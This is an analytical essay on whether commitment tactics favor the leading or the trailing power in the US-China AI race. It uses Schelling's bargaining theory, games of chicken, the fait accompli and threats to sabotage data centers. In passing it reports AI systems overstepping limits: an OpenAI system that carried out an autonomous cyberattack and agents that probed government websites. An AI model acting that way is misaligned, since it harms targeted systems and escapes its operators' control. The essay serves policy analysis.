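# Whether commitment tactics favor the leading or the trailing AI power

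## Commitment, chicken and the gap between the leading and trailing AI powers

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and as of December 2026 the United States is ahead. Each has reasons to influence what the other does next but cannot give it orders, so both may turn to commitment, which means acting now to remove some of one's own later options or make them less attractive. The leader can push its progress and deployment so far that nobody can easily undo them. The laggard can prepare to sabotage the leader's projects, or show that it would rather risk a wider conflict than fall further behind.

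Commitment is harder for the stronger side, despite its advantages in nearly everything else, because committing means getting rid of choices and its rival knows it has many. A leader that is several months ahead could stop for a few weeks and still be ahead, so its claim that it cannot stop is hard to believe. The same claim is easier to believe from a laggard that has run out of good alternatives.

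### Why giving up an option can help

The classic treatment is *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by the economist Thomas Schelling. Someone choosing alone can ignore an extra option, but having one can hurt a bargainer because the rival takes it into account.

In Schelling's example, a man values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, since any buyer would say so. Suppose instead that he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who knows this, and who prefers $16,000 to no sale, will sell at $16,000, so the buyer gains by making any higher price worse for himself.

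Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". He argued that this applies to governments too, since a negotiator whose legislature has fixed the country's position by law may get better terms than one who is free to accept the best offer available. The other side cannot hope to talk the first negotiator down. Freedom of action, which is much of what people mean by national strength, can therefore be a handicap in this kind of bargaining.

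### A game of chicken

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. Each wants the other to yield, and both do worst if neither does. In the AI version, the leader can continue a project that the laggard finds intolerable, or yield by halting it. The laggard can attack the project or escalate the dispute, or it can yield by living with whatever the leader does. The payoffs below are invented, and the first in each pair is for the United States.

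| | China yields | China goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **United States yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **United States goes on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival goes on. Going on brings 1 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, which averages 1 − 11*p*. Yielding brings 0 if the rival also yields and −1 if it goes on, which averages −*p*. Going on is the better choice when 1 − 11*p* > −*p*, or when *p* is below 10%, so even a modest suspicion that the rival will go on makes yielding the better choice.

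The outcome is stable if the United States goes on and China yields, or the reverse, because neither side would then change its choice alone. In a third equilibrium, each side goes on at random one time in ten. Each side's expected payoff is then −0.1, and they collide one time in a hundred. The two players have identical payoffs, which therefore give no reason to expect one to win over the other.

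A power can win by making a visible, irrevocable first move. If the United States has gone on and cannot turn back, China knows that *p* is 100%. China gets −1 if it yields and −10 if it goes on, so it yields, and the United States gets 1 instead of the −0.1 it could otherwise have expected. The strategist Herman Kahn illustrated this with a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. China could get the same payoff by moving first. If both powers commit before either sees the other's move, both get −10.

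Chicken does not fit every part of the AI contest. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 1,535 scenarios for testing language models in strategic situations. It treats brinkmanship as chicken but capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, where continuing to race is the better choice whatever the rival does. It also uses only symmetric games, to study the strategic problem apart from disparities in power or information. Those disparities matter most between a leader and a laggard, so the equal payoffs in the table are only a starting point.

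### What a commitment needs

A commitment works only if it meets four conditions, each harder to meet than it sounds: a side has to make it first, the rival has to see it, the rival has to understand what it rules out, and nobody can be able to reverse it.

Committing first helps a country only if its rival learns of the commitment before making its own. If China binds itself on Monday and American officials learn of it on Wednesday, an American commitment on Tuesday leaves both sides bound to their positions. Revealing a capability can also destroy it. If a laggard has planted malicious code in the leader's data center, the code can't deter the leader while it stays hidden, but revealing it gives the leader a chance to remove it.

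Some steps in AI are irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot call the copies back. The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By contrast, a president can undo a statement that the country will never slow down simply by making another statement.

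Most steps fall in between and only penalize retreat, and the table shows how large the penalty has to be. Suppose the United States has committed itself but can still back out by accepting a penalty *c*. If China goes on regardless, the United States loses 1 + *c* by backing out and 10 by staying the course. The commitment therefore holds only if *c* is larger than 9. With a smaller penalty, China can go on, expecting the United States to retreat, and the United States ends up worse off than if it had never committed. The same reasoning applies to Schelling's buyer, who stood to gain up to $4,000 from the house, so a $5,000 forfeit bound him but a $2,000 forfeit would not have.

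For a commitment to work in AI, perhaps the hardest condition to meet is that the rival understands it. American companies build data centers to make money. If officials in Beijing see a new site as ordinary commerce, they will not conclude that the United States has lost the ability to stop.

### Threats, promises, deterrence and compellence

Pressing ahead with a project is an unconditional move, whereas a threat is a statement that one side will do harm unless the other complies. China might threaten to disable certain American data centers unless a training run stops. Most threats also need a promise to hold back if the other side does comply. If the United States expects China to attack anyway, it has no reason to stop the run. Schelling pointed out that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, because the maker then has to carry it out or back down, while a promise burdens its maker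 when it succeeds, because it then has to be kept.

A commitment is credible if the other side believes it, usually because whoever made it would have an interest in carrying it out when the time came. A threat of sabotage can be hard to make credible for this reason. Once the leader has trained its system and stored copies elsewhere, an attack on the original data center may achieve little and would still invite retaliation, and both sides can see that in advance.

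In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished deterrence, a threat to keep a rival from starting something, from compellence, a threat to make it stop or undo something. An American warning of retaliation for any cyberattack on its data centers is deterrence. A Chinese demand that the United States abandon a training run already under way is compellence. Compellence is generally harder. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, or the rival will stall. A rival complies with a deterrent threat by doing nothing, and can say it never meant to act. Complying with a compellent threat is public, and the rival may fear that giving way once will bring the next demand.

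AI development blurs the line between deterring a rival and demanding that it stop, to the trailing power's disadvantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. But laboratories train new models more or less continuously, so a bid for dominance has no clear starting point. The leader can easily interpret a threat meant as deterrence as a demand to stop work already under way.

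### How far ahead the United States is in late 2026

The American lead in AI models is probably between four and nine months. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Kimi K3 followed in July, and Fortune (2026) noted that analysts had not expected a Chinese model of that strength until early 2027. K3 still trailed the American frontier, however. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the gap was six months, and at least four, and K3 did significantly worse than the newest frontier models in UK AISI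 and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By late November, commentators were describing a widening gap, which Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put at up to nine months. Chinese readers were given a different measure in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which reported a performance gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. Both kinds of figure can be right, because a few percent on a benchmark may take months to make up. Neither government knows the true gap. CAISI's comparison covers publicly released models, and Chinese planners learn little from such tests about what American laboratories are holding back.

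The lead in computing power is far larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI sites has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the largest American site. American officials have good reason to doubt any total for China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in through 2025, and the middle estimate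 of 660,000 would be roughly a third of everything China has. That count leaves out the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of Chinese capacity across data centers of all kinds differ by a factor of 15.

### Two rival answers

Commitment tactics may favor the leader because it can act without threatening. When it trains a stronger model or cuts off a supply of chips, the laggard's position changes whatever the laggard believes. Moonshot, for instance, expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At the extreme, the leader achieves a fait accompli, a change completed before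 the other side can respond, and the laggard must accept it or start a fight. This is the first mover's position in the table, and the leader reaches it in the course of ordinary business. It is doubtful, though, that the leader's advantage is irreversible, since it is a lead of several months, whose size even experts misjudged in July.

The case for the laggard is that it has more to lose by yielding. Suppose China's payoff from yielding while the United States goes on is −6 instead of −1. China now does better by going on whenever 1 − 11*p* > −6*p*, so its threshold doubles from 10% to 20%. This threshold is closely related to what bargaining theorists call critical risk, the highest chance of disaster a side would accept rather than concede. If the payoff from yielding falls to −12, worse than the collision itself, China prefers to go on at every value of *p*. It then needs no device to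 bind itself, because it would carry out its threat anyway. If the United States believes this and its own payoffs have not changed, it yields. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a laggard could become this desperate: if AI promises one state a monopoly on power, its rivals may consider attacking data centers while they still can. But any laggard has an incentive to exaggerate its desperation, and a gap of seven months between chatbots does not by itself endanger a state's survival. The laggard has to convince the leader that it expects the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position.

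The leader may also have a lot to lose by yielding, and how much depends on where the laggard's progress comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important gap is the one that would remain if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If the homegrown part is large, China would keep advancing during an American pause, so the United States would lose a lot by yielding and its refusal to yield would be believable. If most of the progress is derived, China would slow down too, the American lead would be safer, and Beijing would have less reason to believe that the United States had too much to lose by stopping.

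## How a leader can make its progress hard to reverse

The leader can change the laggard's position without making a threat, and it can also make much of its past progress impossible for anyone to undo. It is much harder for the leader to give up its own ability to stop, and a laggard that wants the next project stopped cares mostly about whether the leader decides to continue.

### Why a fait accompli needs no threat

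NSI's *Is Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence in the 21st Century?* (2018) summarizes a talk in which the political scientist Daniel Altman distinguished three ways for a state to get what it wants from a rival. The state can use brute force, coerce the rival into handing something over, or take it by fait accompli and count on the rival to let it go. Coercion fails if the rival doubts the threat, but a fait accompli does not depend on what the rival believes about anyone's future conduct, because the change has already happened. *Salami Tactics* (2021) quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who describe the state that had been defending the old situation as now the challenger, "carrying the burden of having to initiate the risks of a further confrontation".

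Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956 is a standard example of a fait accompli, and War on the Rocks notes that it was not coercive. When President Nasser took over the company that ran the canal, Britain and France had to accept this or fight. They invaded together with Israel, then withdrew under American pressure. Egypt kept the canal, which shows that a fait accompli can succeed even if it starts a war.

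States have gained land by fait accompli far more often than by threats. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* reports that Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state give up territory. These counts leave out failed attempts, so they aren't success rates, but they do suggest that states seldom wait for a rival to hand over what they want.

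In one respect, the comparison with land favors the AI leader. A fait accompli works when the gain is small enough that the rival would rather accept it than fight. An ordinary model upgrade is that small, though a year of them may add up to a change that China would have resisted if it had come all at once. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015) describes the usual countermeasure, which is to set red lines that deter such moves. China would have trouble drawing one because the two governments have no agreed measure of AI capability. But China would have more reason to fight a step that brought the United States close to a decisive strategic advantage. In the game of chicken described earlier, China yields to a committed rival when yielding means a loss of 1 and fights when yielding means a loss of 12, so the leader can rely on a fait accompli most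 when the stakes are lowest.

### What each step binds

The leader's options differ in how fast they work, how much a rival can see, and what it would take to undo them.

| Step | Time needed | What a rival can see | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a new training method | As long as the experiments take | Little, until a product shows the results | Nothing, in practice |
| Embedding models in the economy and the military | Months to years | Most commercial use, less military use | Replacing the models, at a cost |
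| Releasing a model's weights | Hours | Everything | Nothing |
| Storing private copies in many places | Days | Very little | Finding every copy |
| Building more computing sites | A year or more | Large sites, from satellite images | Closing or destroying them |
| Leaving development to competing firms | None, as they already compete | The competition, but not each firm's plans | A law, or an agreement among the firms |

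Knowledge is the most durable of these. Once a laboratory's researchers have found that a training method works, they will still know it even if an attacker destroys the resulting model. But very little of this knowledge is visible from outside. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, write that people outside the frontier companies have a poor understanding of how data, algorithms and model size each contribute to progress. This limits the use of knowledge as a commitment, since a discovery cannot influence Beijing if Beijing has never heard of it. Knowledge also spreads, and a leader can lose its lead when others learn what it knows. Fist, Khan and colleagues think that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China already understand the general technical trends.

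Embedding a model in everyday work makes it harder to remove. In September 2026 President Trump unveiled America.gov, a chatbot meant to help people use government services. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Americans could soon use it to apply for a first passport without visiting an office (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). If the government then closed passport offices, it would have to reopen them before it could remove the chatbot. Military uses could become just as hard to remove once officers stop training people to do the work by hand.

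All this protects the models that the leader already has. In the last section, *c* was the penalty for backing out of a commitment. Embedding raises *c* for withdrawing a current model but has little effect on *c* for not training new ones. It may even make a halt in training easier to bear, because the company keeps earning money from its deployed models.

Releasing a model's weights is quick and permanent, but it also gives the model to the trailing power, so a leader that wants to stay ahead has little reason to do it. Release makes sense against someone who wants to suppress the technology altogether, such as a government planning a ban, because copies will survive the ban.

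Private copies give the leader most of the same protection and keep the model out of its rival's hands. The weights are a file, and anyone who destroys one data center has to assume that a copy exists somewhere else. But running the model at scale takes many chips, and training its successor takes more. If the leader spread those chips among several countries, no single host government could close every site. Trump has suggested that local opposition may push data centers overseas anyway. Washington would still have authority over the American companies that ran them, and the sites could still be attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles.

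### Firms that no official can call off

Competition between private companies comes closest to a real commitment to keep going, because it affects future decisions. Each company may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which described every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It added that the world lacks the tools to set the pace of frontier development deliberately.

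The White House does not run the laboratories, so if a Chinese diplomat asked it to halt a training run, American officials could say, like Schelling's negotiator, that they sympathize but the decision is not theirs. The government gives up nothing under this arrangement, and China can see it without spying.

The government's weakness makes the excuse more believable. Fist and colleagues say that no U.S. institution has the resources to coordinate a slowdown. They recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing center. Companies cannot easily coordinate a slowdown themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns that some kinds of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

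The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, is an example of a truly irrevocable device. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes it as a system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. Once it was triggered, people would have had little chance to override it. American AI development has no such device. Congress can pass a law to restrict it, and the president can press companies directly. An executive order of June 2026 already asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. There are also very few companies to persuade. In late September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft had lunch together at the White House, along with OpenAI's president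 and Elon Musk.

Competition therefore constrains each firm more than it constrains the country. A company that stops alone may lose its customers to its rivals, but a rule that stopped all of them would leave their ranking mostly unchanged. How much such a rule would harm the United States depends on what China did while it was in force.

### Past progress and the next training run

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, use a model that makes the difference between capability and commitment exact. Their players are two competing firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A firm's capability at time *t* is

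*A*(*t*) = *A*(0) + ∫₀ᵗ *a*(*s*) d*s*,

where *a* is its development speed, which runs from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Capability is the running total of past speeds. Since speed is never negative, *A* cannot fall, and nothing the rival does takes past progress away. But the firm chooses *a* afresh at every moment. It can drop to 0 whenever it likes, keep everything it has, and start again later.

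The leader's technical steps all protect *A*, but a commitment to press on would have to fix the future values of *a*, which no stock of knowledge or copies can do. If China demands that the United States abolish a capability that American companies have already developed, American officials can truthfully reply that they have no way to do so. They can't say the same if China demands that a much larger training run not begin next month, because the run will not begin unless someone starts it. Companies that have promised money for data centers are under pressure to use the chips, but they can use them to run existing models instead of to train new ones.

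Automated research could weaken the distinction. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If that continues, existing models might one day continue development with few human decisions, so a leader with a high enough *A* would get a high *a* almost automatically. Even then, the work would need chips and electricity, and people could cut off both as long as they remained in control. A leader that made this cutoff impossible would have something like Dead Hand, but it would also have lost control of its own technology, which is a lot to give up for a bargaining advantage.

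### The visibility dilemma

A commitment has to be visible to influence anyone, but a rival that can see a project also learns when it will finish and where to attack it. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues list espionage first among a laggard's options. Once spies know what to target, insiders can tamper with a model's weights or training data, and hackers can quietly spoil a training run.

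Suppose American officials announce that a decisive training run will begin in March and that nothing can stop it. If China believes them, it may give up, or it may use the months until the run ends to interfere. A leader planning a fait accompli must instead stay quiet until the change is complete and then tell everyone. When Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal company, his men took over its offices while he was still giving the speech that announced it. A leader cannot follow both plans for the same project, because an early announcement gives up the surprise that a fait accompli needs.

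The dilemma is mild for some steps. A company can publish a model's test results without saying where it trained the model, and it can say that backup copies exist without saying where they are. The dilemma is harder for large computing sites, because they are visible in satellite images and the leader needs them for the training runs that a laggard would most want to stop.

Hiding more of its progress is risky for a leader. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to firms whose internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment. The longer this lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it becomes to abandon mutual restraint. If Chinese planners know that American laboratories delay releasing their best models, they cannot be reassured by a few months without major releases.

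Fear of what a rival is hiding could cause an attack. Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so believing that a rival is about to gain a disarming advantage could lead them to attack preventively even if the advantage is imaginary. He also lists concealment among the ways to make an attack look unlikely to succeed. Concealment may therefore help protect a site while also adding to the fear that could lead a rival to attack it.

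Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection for a faster and more open race, because a long period of uncertainty invites miscalculation. Her argument is convincing when the facts would calm the other side, for example by showing that a feared breakthrough is years away, but less so when the facts are alarming. If openness showed China for certain that it was about to fall permanently behind, China would lose its last reason to wait. The leader could try to limit the alarm by promising not to abuse its position, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds that such a promise is hard to make credible to rivals who are already confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them.

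### Could the United States stop?

American companies slowed themselves down several times in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of a leap in its hacking ability, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. It had delayed deployment but continued development, so the episode provides little evidence about whether training can stop.

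In August, OpenAI paused some of its training after one of its systems carried out an autonomous cyberattack, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned run stayed on hold when some of the work resumed, according to Liu (2026) in *OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks*, an article for Chinese readers in the business outlet Yicai. Liu reported that the pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for the newest models that OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI was under financial pressure at the time. Liu also reported that its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a single quarter and that some investors were disappointed with its growth.

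In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites. It said it expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Days later it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). So a leading American company can stop a training run for weeks at least, even while its competitors carry on.

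Stopping the whole American frontier for long enough to matter would sacrifice more of the lead. China lags by seven months on average. If both countries normally advance at the same speed, and every American company halted while China did not slow, a two-week pause would use up about 7% of the lead and a seven-month pause would use up all of it. If China slowed to half speed, the lead would last 14 months. It would last longer if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, as tilmanr and Schaeffer think it may. The claim that the United States cannot stop is plainly false for a pause of a few weeks. It is fairly plausible that the United States would not choose to pause for a year or two if China did not slow.

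In September Amodei asked for roughly a year or two for safety research to catch up. He proposed that companies slow the rate at which models improve, but said this does not mean halting training. Anthropic immediately committed to one step, giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. The other steps require coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments, including authoritarian ones. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the call. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, describes a mixed reaction from policymakers. In November OpenAI made its own proposal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how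 capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

These proposals weaken the claim that nobody can stop the AI industry, because several of the people who would have to stop it have asked for help doing so. But the proposals do not amount to a slowdown. Anthropic's unilateral step concerned access for evaluators, and a chief executive who favors limits on every company has not agreed to accept them alone.

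The White House was the main obstacle to a slowdown. Two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for one, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Later that month he promised to "never stifle" the technology, though he also announced a voluntary accord with the companies that includes internal and external reviews. The United States and China had just agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, and Trump had not wanted to go further. Rugaber and colleagues quoted him as saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

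Trump was explaining that he does not want to stop, which may persuade Beijing more than a claim that he cannot. But that preference will last only until he changes his mind or leaves office, and Congress may not share it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development. It has not passed (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), a post-election analysis, concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

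American companies have profited from talk of an unstoppable race, which gives China another reason to discount it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they used the argument to oppose regulation. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2017, according to the same article, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a huge project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Anyone in Beijing who knows this history will give little weight to a company's claim that it has to keep going.

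Outsiders can see that a laboratory has paused, but they cannot easily tell why. Liu's article on OpenAI's August pause appeared within a day. It quoted online commenters who suspected marketing, or who thought that laboratories might start citing safety whenever a training run went badly. But whatever OpenAI's motive, Chinese readers learned that an American laboratory can stop.

### Whether a lead discourages the follower

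If a visible lead made China give up, the leader would not need to convince anyone that it cannot stop. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers worked out when this happens in races to develop a new technology. In their model, two competitors take turns moving toward a finish line, each pays for its own progress, and only the first to arrive gets the prize. If one competitor is far enough ahead, the other gives up at once.

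Suppose the prize is worth 10 and each step costs 3. The leader needs two more steps and the follower needs three, and each can take one step per turn. The follower would make a profit of 1 if it were alone, since three steps cost 9. But the leader will get there first, so the follower would lose whatever it spent and does best to stop immediately. The leader can then slow down, provided that it would speed up again if the follower came back. Discouraging the follower therefore makes it even less plausible that the leader has to race.

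A follower stays in the race longer when progress depends partly on chance. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that both make more effort as the gap narrows. By this reasoning, a wide gap should discourage China and a narrow one should spur both countries. American behavior fits the prediction about narrow gaps. According to Transformer, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration in 2025, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks cited the model as proof that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke his predecessor's AI rules.

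The AI contest differs from these models in ways that mostly encourage the follower. A company with the second-best model can still make money by selling it. Following is also cheaper than leading when the follower can learn from the leader's results. If each step in the example cost the follower 1 instead of 3, its three steps would cost 3 in total, and it would keep going for any second prize worth more than 3. The contest also has no agreed finish line. A follower that hopes to pass the leader in one jump has reason to keep trying even after coming second many times. The unexpected strength of Kimi K3 in July may have encouraged such hopes.

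It is also uncertain whether China's government is running the same race. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. An American lead in frontier models may neither discourage nor provoke a government with these aims. American rhetoric may provoke it more than American models do. After the Trump administration's 2025 action plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

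On balance, a lead of four to nine months probably discourages China very little, since Chinese companies can sell what they build and may catch up. A lead that looked permanent would be more discouraging, but it would also prompt China to consider slowing the leader down, which a state can try even if it cannot catch up. Harris and Vickers left this option out of their models, in which the follower can only spend more or drop out.

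## How a laggard can threaten to sabotage the leader's AI projects

A laggard might be able to slow the leader down by credibly threatening sabotage, without carrying out an attack. Whether the leader believes the threat depends on how likely sabotage is to succeed, how much the laggard would gain from a delay, and how likely the attack is to start a war. China's threat may be least believable on the second point, because Chinese companies learn a lot from the American projects that China would be attacking.

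### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed

MAIM is based on a fear of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of such a system could overpower even nuclear-armed rivals, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Either way, other states would have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Any capable state could in principle threaten any other, so the United States and China would each be deterring the other, but the leader would be the main target because it would probably reach the dangerous stage first.

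*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research autonomously instead of assisting human researchers, as the clearest case of a bid for dominance. A state would escalate its response in steps, from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down before anyone does much damage.

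Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this arrangement to stay stable on its own. They want states to explain their escalation ladders to each other, discuss where the limits lie, build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and open their projects to inspection. They also advise against hardening a project so heavily that a rival sees it as escalation. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that laboratories would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but little enough that foreign governments could watch their progress and interfere with it. That is a lot to ask of the leader, which would have to leave its best projects exposed to its main rival.

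The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, under which neither Cold War superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply. But a state practicing MAIM attacks before its rival's project succeeds, rather than retaliating after an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of the nuclear peace, which held because neither side could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the mechanisms differ and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

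### When the laggard would carry out the threat

Let *s* be the chance that sabotage works, *B* the value of the resulting delay to the laggard, *e* the chance that the attack leads to war, and *C* what that war would cost the laggard. The laggard would carry out its threat if

*s* × *B* > *e* × *C*.

Suppose that *B* is 20 and *C* is 90, in arbitrary units, and *e* is 10%. The right-hand side is then 9, so the threat is credible only if sabotage works more than 45% of the time. If it works half the time, the left-hand side is 10 and the laggard would attack. If it works 40% of the time, the left-hand side is 8 and the threat is a bluff.

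Nobody can estimate *s* that precisely. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear strike has a very high probability of causing devastation, while attacks on AI development are still theoretical. The leader also has to guess the laggard's estimate of *s*. If China puts *s* at 50% and American officials assume that China puts it at 40%, the Americans will dismiss a threat that China then carries out.

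The chance of war depends on the kind of attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even an attack without missiles could be very dangerous for China. A missile strike would be worse. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that China seems unable to launch a long-range strike that the United States would know was not nuclear. He expects China to be much less likely to carry out more severe attacks.

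Covert sabotage carries much less risk. If the chance of war is 0.5%, the right-hand side drops to 0.45, and a delay worth 20 would justify an attempt with a 3% chance of success. Karl Mueller makes the general point, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that poor odds do not discourage an attacker who would lose little by trying. But a covert operation is also likely to achieve less. If it would set the leader back only a few weeks, and the laggard values that delay at 1 instead of 20, the operation again needs a more than 45% chance of success.

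Secrecy also makes threats harder to use. An attacker hides its identity to escape retaliation, but a state that wants a concession has to identify itself. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who poses it. They are right about that deterrent effect, but a general fear of sabotage is less useful for bargaining, because the United States cannot make a deal with an attacker it cannot identify.

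### Why stopping a project is harder than preventing one

A Chinese threat would nearly always be compellence rather than deterrence, because it would concern American work already under way. Compellence is harder, partly because the United States has already paid for the project.

Suppose a project costs the leader 20 to set up and will be worth 30 if it succeeds. The leader is sure that China will attack if the project goes ahead, that sabotage would work half the time, and that the attack would bring a 10% chance of a war that would do the leader 90 in damage. Before it spends anything, the leader can expect 15 from the project, minus 9 for the risk of war and 20 for the setup, which comes to −14, so it does better not to start. Once it has spent the 20, it can't get the money back by stopping. Continuing is now worth 15 − 9 = 6 and stopping is worth 0, so the leader continues, even though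 the same threat would have kept it from starting.

The example assumes that the leader recovers nothing by stopping. If the leader could earn more than 6 by using its chips for something else, it would give in. China would therefore have a better chance if it demanded an end to one kind of training than if it demanded that the data centers shut down.

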